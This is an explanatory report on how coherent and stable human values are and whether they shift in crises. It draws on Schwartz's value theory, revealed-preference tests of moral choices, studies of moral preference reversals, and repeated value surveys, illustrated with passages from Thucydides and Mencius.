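# How consistent human values are, and why they hold in ordinary times but shift in crises

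## What consistency and stability mean for a person's values

Values are the abstract goals and standards a person uses to judge actions and events, such as security, honesty, freedom and care for others. People appeal to their values when they choose a job, bring up a child or vote, and they expect to be able to predict how others will act from theirs. Psychologists and sociologists have measured values for decades, mostly with questionnaires. Long before that, historians and moral philosophers wondered how well values survive hunger and war. Many people believe that a person's values are only loosely consistent with one another, stay stable from one ordinary year to the next, and change in an emergency.

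That belief combines three claims. The coherence claim is that a person's values, judgments and choices at any one time fit together only moderately well. The stability claim is that a person's values stay much the same over the years in ordinary life. The crisis claim is that those values weaken when many people face a serious threat at the same time.

Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. A grocer might care about both treating her customers fairly and looking after her family. If she thinks it wrong for a shop to favour friends but keeps the best peaches for her sister, her values clash, so the coherence claim is true of her. The stability claim is false if she ranks fairness first in spring and family first by autumn, and the crisis claim is false if she carries on as before when a flood cuts off the town. Only the stability claim is true of a second grocer,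 who has put fairness first for twenty years, makes her sister queue like everybody else, and in the flood sells her last bottled water at the usual price to whoever comes first. Only the crisis claim is true of a third, whose ranking changes with every new friend, though she applies each ranking strictly while it lasts. No friend ever made her drop fairness, but when the flood comes she drops it within the hour and locks the water in the back room.

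So a survey in which people's values barely move over ten quiet years leaves open what those people would do in a flood.

### Values and value systems

Most of the survey evidence rests on the work of one psychologist, Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, which he wrote for the European Social Survey, lists six features of values. Values are beliefs tied to feeling, and they refer to desirable goals. They apply across situations, so honesty matters at work, in sport and at home, whereas an attitude or a norm usually concerns a particular action or object. Values serve as standards, and people rank them by importance. Finally, the trade-off among all the relevant values guides an action. Going to church, for example, may serve tradition and security but work somewhat against pleasure and independence.

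A value system is a person's values, ranked by importance. Coherence is the degree to which a person's values, judgments or choices at one time fit together without contradiction. Stability is the degree to which the values stay the same over time. A person can have either one without the other. For example, a fanatic with highly coherent values can convert to the opposite creed a year later, and someone with contradictory values can keep them for life.

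### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz sorts values into ten kinds and arranges them in a circle. The first five, in order around the circle, are self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (personal success by the standards of one's society) and power (status, and control over people and resources). The next three are security (the safety and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself), conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break their expectations) and tradition (respect for inherited customs and ideas). The last two are benevolence (care for the people one deals with often) and universalism (tolerance and protection for all people and for nature), which is beside self-direction.

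Neighbouring values on the circle share a motive, while values on opposite sides conflict. Someone pursuing personal success will often gain power along the way and will often have less time for a friend who needs help. Two dimensions summarise the pattern. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

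Schwartz tested the circle on 210 samples from 67 countries, 64,271 people in all, using a statistical method that maps value items by how closely people's ratings of them go together. Much the same arrangement appeared across the samples. However, Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, notes that in Schwartz's earlier data, mostly from teachers and students in 20 countries, the items grouped as expected nearly everywhere but in China. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) set out a later version of the theory that divides the circle into 19 narrower values.

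In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz calls people's value systems "coherent structures". In terms of the circle, a person's values are coherent when their importance peaks at one point and declines in both directions to a low point roughly opposite. For example, a person might rank security highest, conformity and tradition just below it, and stimulation lowest. Someone who ranks power and universalism joint first lacks this coherence and will repeatedly face choices where serving one value works against the other.

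This is a fairly weak kind of coherence, since a person can want both a promotion and a just world without contradiction. The circle is also a pattern in the combined answers of many people, and a sample can fit it closely even when many of its members do not. Evidence for the circle therefore leaves the coherence claim largely untested for any one person, and it does not test whether that person's judgments about actual cases agree with one another.

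### Three measures of sameness

To find out where a person stands on the circle, Schwartz recommended a questionnaire of 21 short portraits. One describes someone who likes to think up new ideas and do things in an original way. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and researchers turn the answers into scores. If the same people answer again some years later, researchers have at least three ways to judge whether their values have stayed the same, and these can give different results.

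The ratings in this table are invented. Three people rate two values in two different years, and 6 is the highest rating.

| | Security, first year | Security, second year | Self-direction, first year | Self-direction, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Omar | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Lena | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

In both years, Lena rates security higher than Omar does, and Omar rates it higher than Ruth does. Rank-order consistency, meaning that people keep their positions relative to one another on a value, is therefore perfect, and a researcher who computed nothing else would report that security had not changed. Yet everyone's rating of security rose by two steps, which is very large on a six-step scale. This is mean-level change, a rise or fall in the average importance that a group gives to a value. Within-person consistency concerns how each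 person orders their own values. Ruth puts self-direction above security in both years and Lena puts security above self-direction in both, but Omar's order switches. If the flood came between the two years, a researcher could fairly report from these ratings either that values held steady or that they shifted sharply.

Some people rate almost everything as important and others hardly anything, so Schwartz advises researchers to correct for a person's general habit of rating high or low, for example by subtracting each person's average rating. In the table, this correction makes self-direction fall from half a point above people's averages to half a point below, although none of the three rated it lower. The correction makes sense if trade-offs drive conduct. But it means that when a survey reports a decline in the importance of freedom or adventure during a crisis, the whole decline may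 come from people rating security higher.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, applied all three measures to 1,599 Dutch people whom they followed from 2008 to 2020. A correlation of 1 would mean no change of order, and 0 would mean no relation. The order of a person's values in 2008 correlated with their order in 2020 at 0.61 on average. The rank-order correlation, averaged over nine values, was 0.44. The average importance of values changed mainly among the youngest generation. The rank-order correlation was only 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, so most of the shortfall from 1 was there after a single year, which looks more like imprecise answering than twelve years of changing minds. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, found among 2,875 Australian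 adults that more important values tended to be more stable over two years.

The wording of a questionnaire also affects how stable values appear. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart's well-known measure sorts people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and postmaterialists, who put self-expression and quality of life first. Schwartz cites a study in which researchers replaced one of the national goals on its list, "fighting rising prices", with "creating more jobs". The jobs wording produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices wording produced more when inflation was high, though people's deeper priorities may not have differed. Schwartz concluded that surveys of basic values should avoid items tied to particular conditions. That is sound advice for his purpose, but it makes it harder to test whether values shift in crises, because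 questions written to be insensitive to circumstances will tend to show stable values even when circumstances change.

### Stated values, judgments and conduct

A grocer's answers on a questionnaire are her stated values. Her opinion of a rival who triples the price of water during a flood is a judgment about a case, and the price she charges for her own water is conduct. Any one of these can change without the others, yet evidence about one is often presented as evidence about another.

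Oyserman describes a value system as a set of criteria for judging behaviour, rather than a record of how people behave. In her account, values influence a choice when something in the situation brings them to mind, and probably not otherwise. For example, people who value loyalty and respect for authority tend to trust government more when they are thinking about defence spending, but not when they are thinking about health care. Two sincerely held values may also call for opposite actions in the same situation. So if a grocer ticks "fairness" on a questionnaire in May and overcharges customers in June, she may not have meant her answer, she may not have thought about fairness when she overcharged them, or she may have put something else she cares about first.

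Schwartz takes seriously the worry that people only pay lip service to their values. He replies that the ten values correlate as predicted with a range of behaviour, including voting, delinquency and the choice of a medical specialty. He adds that in studies in Finland and Israel, people's desire to present themselves well was unrelated to how important they said their values were. This is decent evidence that stated values are more than talk. But the behaviour is mostly from ordinary life, so the correlations are little evidence of how people act in a crisis, such as when water is running out.

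### Weakened or outweighed

In this report, a crisis is a period in which many people face an unusual and serious threat to life, safety or livelihood. Leijen and colleagues, following Schwartz, list war, famine, economic crisis and pandemics as events in society at large that may change adults' values, and they separate these from physical ageing and from personal turning points such as marriage or retirement. An earthquake therefore counts as a crisis, but one person's cancer diagnosis does not, however much it affects that person. The threat must also be unusual. By the tenth year of a war, people may be used to the threat, and values that have changed by then may have become stable again as part of a new ordinary life.

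The claim that values weaken in a crisis can mean two things. When the grocer locks up the water, fairness may matter less to her than it did a week ago, which would mean her value system has changed. Or fairness may matter just as much to her, but she puts her children's thirst ahead of the queue, as she would have said before the flood. In that case her value system is the same and only her circumstances have changed.

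An exchange in *Mencius* (translated by Eno, 2016), the book of the Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, illustrates this difference. Somebody asks a disciple whether ritual matters more than food. The disciple says it does, but cannot answer when asked whether a man should starve for the sake of ritual. Mencius replies that gold is heavier than feathers, but nobody means that a buckle's worth of gold is heavier than a cartload of feathers. In the same way, extreme hunger outweighs a minor point of ritual without changing the general ranking. He then gives a case in which ritual outweighs hunger, asking whether you would twist your elder brother's arm to get the food.

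Schwartz describes one way the importance of a value can itself change. People generally give more importance to values they can easily attain and less to values they are blocked from pursuing, so workers with freedom in their jobs come to care more about self-direction. Security and power are exceptions, because people who lack safety or material means come to value them more. If that is right, long hardship should raise the importance of security and power. It should also lower the importance of the values opposite them in Schwartz's circle, including self-direction and universalism, which would be weakening in the strict sense.

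We can't tell from a single day's conduct which reading is right. It would help to know the grocer's trade-off weight, which is how much of one good a person will give up for a given amount of another. If she would always have closed the shop after three days without water, and she closed it after three days, then her family's need outweighed her fairness. If she now closes it after an afternoon without water, fairness has become less important to her.

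### Thucydides and Mencius

The claim that values shift in crises is old. In *The Civil War at Corcyra*, Thucydides describes how the popular party on that Greek island killed its enemies over seven days in 427 BCE, during the war between Athens and Sparta. Some victims were killed over private grudges, and others by men who owed them money. He comments that cities and individuals have better sentiments in peace and prosperity because no sudden necessity presses on them. War, which he calls "a violent teacher" as translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Thucydides, 3.82 2-3* (2012), takes away the easy supply of daily needs.

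Translators disagree about what war drags down to the level of men's circumstances. That rendering has their "passions", an older one has their "characters", and Henry Dale's nineteenth-century version of Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* has their "tempers". The choice matters because a change of temper may pass with the war, while a change of character may not. Thucydides' famous remark about words changing their meaning more clearly describes a change in how people judged particular cases while their values stayed the same. People at Corcyra still admired courage and despised cowardice, but they now called recklessness courage and caution cowardice. Yet Thucydides also writes that men set revenge above religion and gain above justice, which is a change in the order of importance, so his account supports both readings of "weaken".

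Mencius made a similar observation about harvests. In Eno's translation, most young men are "compliant" in good years and most are "vicious" when the crops fail. The older English version in the Chinese Text Project's *Gaozi I* has "good" instead of "compliant", which makes the remark more about character and less about behaviour. Either way, Mencius denies that the young men were born different. He compares them to barley, where the same seed comes up unevenly because soil, rain and labour differ. But he did not think the heart always recovers. A few lines later he describes a wooded mountain stripped bare by felling and grazing, and he warns that a person worn down day after day can end up not far from a beast.

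Both writers relied only on what they had seen and heard, and both described most people, not all. Mencius insisted that there were exceptions. He said that even a beggar who needs a bowl of rice to survive will refuse it if someone tramples on it before offering it.

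## Tests of whether moral choices fit together

Mencius's remark about gold and feathers implies that nobody can say whether ritual matters more than food without knowing how much of each is at stake. Economists who test coherence start from the same idea. They have each person make many choices between amounts of two goods, rather than rank generosity against self-interest, and they vary how much of one good the person must give up to get more of the other. Then they check whether a single set of priorities could explain all the choices.

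### Revealed preference

Suppose a woman divides an income of 10 between herself and a stranger. Economists call each possible outcome a bundle and write it as a pair, so (2, 4) means 2 units for her and 4 for the stranger. Prices are written the same way, so at prices (1, 2) each unit for herself costs 1 and each unit for the stranger costs 2. She can then afford (10, 0), (0, 5) or a mixture such as (2, 4).

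When a person chooses one bundle, economists say it is "directly revealed preferred" to every other bundle she could have chosen. They can also infer a preference from a chain of choices. If she chose A when she could have had B, and on another occasion chose B when she could have had C, then A is "indirectly revealed preferred" to C, even if she never had to choose between A and C.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) applies when a person's choices show that A is revealed preferred to B, either directly or through a chain of other choices. She must then never choose B when A would have cost less than she spent, because she could have had A and something more.

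Let xᵢ be the bundle a person chose at prices pᵢ, and let pᵢ·x be the cost of any bundle x at those prices. Then xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to x if pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·x. The notation xᵢ R xⱼ means that a chain of such comparisons, of any length, leads from xᵢ to xⱼ. GARP requires that pⱼ·xⱼ ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ whenever xᵢ R xⱼ.

*Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) explains that the economist Hal Varian, building on earlier theorems by Sydney Afriat, showed that some well-behaved ordering of preferences could have produced a person's choices from budgets like these if, and only if, the choices satisfy GARP. "Well-behaved" means roughly that the person never minds having more of either good and likes a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one. The researcher doesn't have to know in advance what the person cares about to run this test.

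### A contradiction and its size

The woman now makes two choices, each with an income of 10. She chooses (2, 4) when prices are (1, 2), and (4, 2) when prices are (2, 1).

| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| Prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

Each time, the bundle she turned down would have cost only 8. On the first occasion, she could have bought (4, 2) and spent the remaining 2 on herself, for a total of (6, 2). She chose (2, 4) instead, so she must like (2, 4) better than (4, 2). On the second occasion, she could have bought (2, 4) and spent the remaining 2 on the stranger, for a total of (2, 6). She chose (4, 2) instead, so she must also like (4, 2) better than (2, 4), which contradicts the first preference.

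Her choices look odd even without the algebra. She gives the stranger more when giving is expensive and keeps more when keeping is expensive. A selfish person wouldn't do that, and neither would someone who always split the money equally.

Afriat also proposed a measure of how serious such a contradiction is, called the critical cost efficiency index. Economists find it by shrinking the budgets until the contradiction goes away. For a fraction e between 0 and 1, xᵢ counts as revealed preferred to x only if e(pᵢ·xᵢ) ≥ pᵢ·x, meaning that the person could have bought x with that fraction of the money they spent. GARP then requires e(pⱼ·xⱼ) ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ whenever such a chain leads from xᵢ to xⱼ. The index is the highest e at which no contradiction remains.

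In the example, an e of 0.81 leaves budgets of 8.10. Each rejected bundle costs 8, so she could still have afforded it with money left over, and the contradiction stands. At 0.80 the budgets are exactly 8 and nothing is left over, so the two choices are compatible with her liking both bundles equally. Her index is therefore 0.80. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. No value naturally separates coherent people from incoherent ones, but many economists use the threshold of 0.95 that Varian suggested.

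### Giving money to a stranger

Andreoni and Miller gave this test to 176 students from economics courses. Each student divided tokens with another student they could not identify, and a token could be worth more to one of them than to the other. In one decision, a student had 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 points if passed on. Most students made eight such decisions, and the 34 in the last session made eleven. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one of each student's decisions, chosen at random.

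Eighteen of the 176 students contradicted themselves at least once. Fourteen of them still scored 1 on the index, because the slightest change to a choice would have removed the contradiction. Only three students scored below 0.95, and the lowest score, 0.83, was still higher than that of the woman in the example.

These results are informative only if someone with incoherent priorities would probably have failed the test. To check this, Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. With eight budgets, 78% of them violated GARP, and with eleven budgets, 95% did. Anyone who keeps everything every time cannot fail the test, and 40 of the students did this. To allow for that, the researchers simulated a second population, drawing each answer at random from the real students' answers to the same question. About 76% of this population violated GARP with eight budgets and 86%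 with eleven. The real students were far more consistent than either simulated group.

Harder tests tend to find more contradictions. Andreoni and Miller cite an experiment on ordinary consumer choices with seven budgets, in which only 49% of random choosers would have failed and the results supported rational choice. In another, with eight goods and twenty budgets, 99% of random choosers would have failed, and 30 to 50% of the real participants did fail. Some of that gap may reflect the difficulty of choosing among eight goods. Still, the finding that 98% of people are consistent applies to people facing eight or eleven simple choices.

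The last session also tested the assumption that nobody minds having more. The researchers fixed the division of points, for instance 10 for the student and 130 for the other person, and let the student set the value of a point from 0 to 10 cents. Any value below 10 cents left both people with less money. Eight students chose a lower value at least once, mostly when the other person was getting far more. A dislike of inequality could explain all the choices of four of them, but the other four made choices that fitted no ordering of the kind the researchers allowed. One of those four had made no contradictory choices on the original eleven budgets.

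### Soldiers and civilians

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) applied GARP to a much harsher moral problem than sharing a few dollars. They asked 1,745 American adults what they felt was morally right in a war between two countries. Country A is certain to win, and it can end the war sooner by bombing country B's civilians. The more civilians it kills, the fewer soldiers die. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if there is no bombing, and every four civilians killed save about six soldiers, so killing 4 million civilians will save almost all the soldiers.

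The dilemma makes people choose between sparing civilians and saving soldiers, much as a budget makes shoppers choose between two goods. The number of soldiers saved for each civilian killed corresponds to the relative price of the goods, and it ranged from 1.17 to 7 across 21 scenarios. Earlier dilemmas, in which people decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, allow only two extreme answers. In 15 of the 21 war scenarios, people could also choose something in between, and 71% of people did so at least once.

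Each person went through the scenarios twice. One round described both the civilians and the soldiers as unwilling participants in the war. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. In each round, between 71% and 78% of people never violated GARP, depending on the description, and 94% made at most seven of a possible 152 violations. Simulated people who answered at random made a median of 61 violations, and only about 1% made none. Another simulation drew its answers from those of the real respondents, so they varied with the exchange rate as the real answers did on average, but its median was still 45 violations.

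The headline figures make people look slightly more consistent than they are, because anyone who gave the same extreme answer all 21 times passed automatically. Among people who sometimes compromised, 59% made no violations when both groups were unwilling. That is lower than the headline 71%, but higher than the 39% among even those simulated people who were perfectly consistent except for one random slip.

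People's answers also changed with the description, as expected. Guzmán and colleagues estimated the weight that the average answers put on civilian lives, where 0.5 means that a civilian and a soldier count equally. The weight was 0.61 when nobody was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. These changes aren't contradictory, because most people think consent matters to who should bear the risks of war. But they mean that how a person weighs one kind of life against another depends on the facts of the case.

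Researchers disagree about how people manage to be so consistent. In the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory, an alarm-like emotional response makes harming innocent people feel forbidden, while slower reasoning adds up the lives saved. Guzmán and colleagues took this to mean that people could not weigh the two considerations against each other. Greene replied that his theory allows compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that no version of the theory explains why the compromises were consistent with one another. They believe an unconscious system weighs the competing values and picks the best available option.

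The rule "always kill half the civilians" satisfies GARP, apart from errors caused by rounding to whole millions, because a person who spends a fixed share of every budget on each good never contradicts herself. Guzmán and colleagues' argument that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that satisfy GARP therefore seems too strong, as does their argument that conscious reasoning couldn't have done so because a person would have to track up to 435 comparisons. The average respondent wasn't following that rule, since the share of soldiers saved rose when each civilian death saved more of them. But some individuals may have been, and passing the test doesn't prove that they weighed the choices carefully.

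### The same question in another form

In both experiments, every question a person answered had the same form. Psychologists have also studied what happens when the same moral problem is presented in different forms. Equivalent ways of asking should produce the same judgments, a principle known as procedure invariance. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) tested this principle in six studies with 719 people in total and found three ways moral judgments violate it.

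*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), an earlier conference poster by the same group, describes several of these experiments in detail. One experiment asked about 50 people whether it was right to kill one person directly to save 50 others, in six different stories. On average, they approved in about four of the six. Other people read the same stories and wrote down how many lives would have to be at stake to make the killing right. Their answers implied that they would approve of killing one person to save 50 in about five and a half of the six stories.

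In other experiments, people compared a direct, very violent killing that saves 100 others with an indirect killing, carried out through some intervening mechanism, that saves 5. When people chose the more morally right action, they picked the violent killing in 60% of the pairs. In a "matching" task, they filled in a missing number so that the two actions were equally right. Someone who writes that the violent killing would have to save 20 people to match the indirect one implies that it is the better action when it saves 100. By that measure, people favoured the violent killing in 92% of the pairs. The gap was similar when matching (93%) was compared with ratings (53%).

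A plausible explanation is that people think about numbers when they have to fill one in, and about the violence when they only have to choose. The two tasks may also not be quite equivalent. Someone who believes that no number of lives could justify a brutal killing may feel pushed to write a number anyway, which would exaggerate the reversal.

The third reversal is weaker. People who saw only one kind of killing rated violent killing much worse than indirect killing, with averages of 0.13 and 1.32. People who saw both rated violent killing slightly better, at 0.59 against 0.50. The shift was statistically significant, but a difference of 0.09 is tiny given how widely individual ratings varied, so it would be fairer to say that the gap disappeared than that it reversed.

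Most of these comparisons are between different people, which makes it hard to tell whether any one person is incoherent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such designs can't accurately measure how common framing effects are. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how a case is described or presented. Suppose half of one group approves of an action under one description, and half of another group approves under a different description. This could happen because the description makes no difference to anybody, or because everybody would switch, half of them in each direction.

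Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of framing effect on the same people and concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments, though not all, are unreliable. Landy and colleagues also tested the same people on different tasks. In two sessions about two weeks apart, 134 undergraduates completed the matching task and either the choice or the rating task. They favoured the violent killing in 86% of the pairs when matching and 53% when choosing or rating. Some students may have changed their minds between sessions, but random changes would not push the answers so heavily in one direction. Students who said they trusted their intuitions were somewhat more prone to reversals, although the correlation was only 0.24.

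The effect of wording alone is much smaller. McDonald (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that described the same outcome in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. The average effect between groups was half a standard deviation, falling to 0.22 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One preprint, *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, found that framing had no significant effect on 1,040 people's choices in the trolley dilemma. By comparison, the differences between matching and choosing or rating in separate groups were well over one standard deviation, though each came from fewer than 100 people. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found the same kind of reversal with 500 people who compared treatments. Participants gave more weight to a treatment's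 effectiveness in matching tasks and to the patient's quality of life in choices and ratings. A replication by an unconnected group would be more convincing.

Education doesn't seem to make moral choices more consistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers, including specialists in the issues the dilemmas raise. For the types of case they studied, expertise didn't reduce the effect of wording or presentation order on people's judgments.

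### Passing one test and failing the other

The same person can produce both the results that suggest people are coherent and the results that suggest they are not. Imagine a man who compares a violent killing with an indirect killing that saves 5 people. When he fills in how many people the violent killing must save to be equally acceptable, he always writes 20. When he chooses between the two killings, he accepts the violent one only if it saves at least 1,000. A researcher who used only one of these methods would find a perfectly consistent threshold, even after a hundred questions. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the two sets of answers. If the violent killing saves 100 people, his written answers imply that he should accept it, but his choices imply that he should reject it.

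GARP experiments vary the amounts but keep the format constant, to test whether a person applies the same weights throughout one task. Reversal experiments present the same moral problem in different formats to test whether the weights carry over to a different task. People seem to do well on the first test and rather badly on the second. The two sets of researchers give similar explanations. Guzmán and colleagues think the mind constructs a temporary ranking of the options for the situation at hand, and Landy and colleagues think people sometimes construct moral judgments in the moment, to suit the context and the task.

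Calling people "moderately coherent" therefore leaves out that their judgments fit together closely when the question keeps its form, and much less closely when the form changes. This also makes it harder to use trade-off weights as evidence that the grocer's fairness has weakened. If she named a limit in spring, she would be answering a question about a number of days, but in the flood she would be choosing between her customers and her children. Landy's students gave very different answers when the question changed less than that, even though they were in no danger.

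The budget experiments may miss some contradictions even within one format. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, found that adding an option to a set can reverse people's ethical choices between the options already there. Budget experiments change the prices from one decision to the next, but they aren't designed to add an option to an otherwise identical set, so a person can pass them and still be prone to these reversals.

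### Bad values and brief ones

GARP measures only whether a person's priorities agree with one another, so someone with terrible values can still be perfectly coherent. The 40 students who kept every token scored as well as the 25 who always gave both people equal payoffs. In the war dilemma, a respondent who would bomb every available civilian in all 21 scenarios passes, as does one who would never bomb any.

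These experiments also don't show that the priorities last. Guzmán and colleagues' session took about 15 minutes, and most of Andreoni and Miller's took less than an hour. To find out whether people still give the same weights a year later, or after a disaster, researchers have to test again. Some have done so by repeating judgments of the same dilemma and by running giving experiments across a recession. The war respondents were judging an imaginary case, and Andreoni and Miller's students shared real money but had only a few dollars at stake.

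If Guzmán and colleagues' theory is right, the ranking that produced all those consistent answers disappears once the problem is over. Whatever the mind builds the ranking from could still last from year to year, and a person with stable values would be someone who builds much the same ranking each time the problem comes up.

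## Repeated surveys in ordinary times

To find out whether people produce much the same ranking of values each time, researchers have surveyed the same people again, some after a week and others after several years. One group asked teenagers about the same values at home, at school and as citizens. The results show how much answers vary when nothing unusual has happened. To conclude that a crisis affected people's values, researchers need to find something beyond this ordinary variation, such as a larger change or one that most people make in the same direction.

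### Years apart

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster et al., 2019) reviewed 19 publications on 25 samples of adults who had answered questions about Schwartz's values at least twice. People mostly kept their positions relative to one another. The rank-order correlations were "moderate to high", even among people who had gone through a potentially life-changing transition between surveys. The importance people gave their values changed slightly, but rarely as theories or comparisons of older and younger people would predict.

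Few such studies have run for long. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes an exception, a panel of 242 German peace activists and sympathisers who were 28 on average in 1999 and 46 in 2017. Every three and a half years they rated ten values, including helpfulness, social order and success, and the researchers combined the ratings into the four broad groups of Schwartz's circle. The rank-order correlations from one survey to the next ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

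Those correlations cover gaps of three and a half years, so they don't show how well a person's position in 1999 predicted their position in 2017. Another statistic, the intraclass correlation, uses all the surveys at once. By this measure, between 55% and 58% of the variation in ratings came from lasting differences between people. The rest came from the same person giving different ratings in different years.

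The averages also changed gradually. On a nine-point scale, the importance of conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) rose from 4.67 to 5.16 over the 18 years. Self-transcendence rose by about 0.2 and self-enhancement fell by about as much, while openness to change fell in the activists' thirties and then recovered. Even the rise in conservation, the largest of these changes, was less than 0.03 of a point a year. If conservation values rose by a quarter of a point in the first year of a war, that would equal about nine years of ordinary change.

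Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values change during adulthood, contrary to what they present as the consensus. The disagreement is partly about what counts as stable. A half-point rise over 18 years is real change, but slow enough that friends might not notice it. Peace activists are an unusual group, but in a representative sample of Germans, self-transcendence and conservation also rose with age and self-enhancement fell. These years were not entirely calm, since they included the 2008 financial crisis.

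### How noise can look like change

A rank-order correlation of 0.6 between two surveys could mean that people's values have partly changed, or only that people answered imprecisely. For example, a tired woman might tick 4 where she would normally tick 5, or a man might take "success" to mean money in one survey and a happy family in the next.

Suppose that each answer is the sum of a person's actual value, T, and a random error, e, which is different every time. If nobody's value changes between two surveys, the correlation between the two sets of answers is

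reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)),

where Var means how much a quantity varies from person to person. If errors vary as much as values do, the correlation is only 0.5, although everyone's values are exactly what they were. If the values have changed as well, the observed correlation is the reliability multiplied by the correlation between the actual values. An observed 0.45 could therefore mean that a poor questionnaire (reliability 0.5) measured very stable values (0.9), or that an excellent questionnaire (0.9) measured unstable ones (0.5).

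The same survey can therefore be read to mean either that many people have no settled view and make up an answer on the spot, or that they have firm values and the questions measure them badly.

Surveying people at more than two points in time helps to separate noise from change. Noise lowers the correlation straight away and then does no further damage, whereas lasting changes accumulate. In the Dutch panel that Leijen and colleagues followed, the rank-order correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. Suppose that the reliability, ρ, was the same each time, and that the actual values correlated at a from each year to the next, with changes accumulating steadily. Then

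ρa = 0.53 and ρa¹² = 0.44.

Dividing one equation by the other gives a¹¹ = 0.83, so a is about 0.98 and ρ is about 0.54. The correlation between people's actual values in 2008 and in 2020 would then be a¹², or about 0.82, nearly twice the observed correlation.

That estimate assumes that any change that doesn't last is an error, so if a grocer really does care less about fairness on bad days, the difference counts as noise. This makes sense for measuring her long-run values, but the daily changes still affect her customers. The estimate also assumes that errors are unrelated from one survey to the next. If a man misreads the same question in the same way every year, his mistake will look like a stable value.

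Researchers can also reduce noise by asking several questions about the same value and averaging the answers, because the errors partly cancel out. With k equally good questions, the reliability becomes

Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)/k).

If one question has a reliability of 0.4, the average of three such questions has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of ten has 0.87. Two researchers could survey the same people about the same unchanging value and report very different correlations just because one asked a single question and the other asked ten. Averaging also helps decide between the two readings, because if people had no values behind their answers, Var(T) would be zero and no number of questions would raise the correlation.

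However, averaging can hide changes. A grocer who becomes stricter about prices and laxer about queues may get the same average fairness score as before.

### At home, at school and as a citizen

People can also give different answers on the same day, depending on which part of their life they have in mind. A boy may badly want to beat his classmates in a maths test but have no wish to beat his brother at anything.

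In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) studied 2,008 adolescents from the majority populations of Israel and Germany. The adolescents rated how important it was to them to be polite, creative, successful and so on, separately for their roles as family members, as students, and as Israelis or Germans. The ratings covered four of Schwartz's values: achievement, benevolence, conformity and self-direction.

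For every value, the ratings in any two roles were positively correlated, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.60. The average correlation was 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany. So a girl who cares more about politeness at home than most girls do will probably also care more about it at school, though there are many exceptions.

The averages that Daniel and colleagues print for single values are probably Fisher z scores, which are correlations transformed for averaging. The average for achievement in Germany is 0.64, higher than any of the correlations it summarises. A z score of 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and converting the averages for all four values back in this way gives almost exactly the overall figures of 0.42 and 0.52.

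These correlations measure only whether people keep their positions relative to one another. Daniel and Knafo had found earlier that the average importance young people give a value varies with their role. Achievement matters a lot to them as students, and conformity and benevolence matter a lot to them as family members. If the average can change when young people go home from school, a change in the average during a crisis doesn't by itself show that people have become different.

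It is hard to say how much of the inconsistency between roles is real. In a pilot study, 48 adolescents answered the same questionnaire twice, 24 days apart, and their ratings of the same value in the same role correlated at only 0.49, about as low as the correlations between different roles. Daniel and colleagues still think the roles make a real difference, because the adolescents rated their values in every role in one sitting and could remember what they had just written. The argument is reasonable, but 48 people are too few to settle it. An earlier study of Schwartz's values found correlations of 0.66 to 0.88 after two weeks, and by that standard the roles matter more.

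Daniel and colleagues also surveyed 2,016 adolescents from minorities: Arab citizens of Israel, immigrants from the former Soviet Union in both countries, and Turkish immigrants in Germany. Their values as family members, students and citizens correlated with one another much as the majority's did. The researchers also asked about their values as members of their ethnic group. In Israel, these correlated positively with their values in the other roles (0.19 to 0.48). In Germany, the correlations for conformity and self-direction were negative (−0.23 to −0.41). Adolescents there who cared more than others about conformity as Turks or as immigrants from the former Soviet Union tended to care less about it at home, at school and as Germans.

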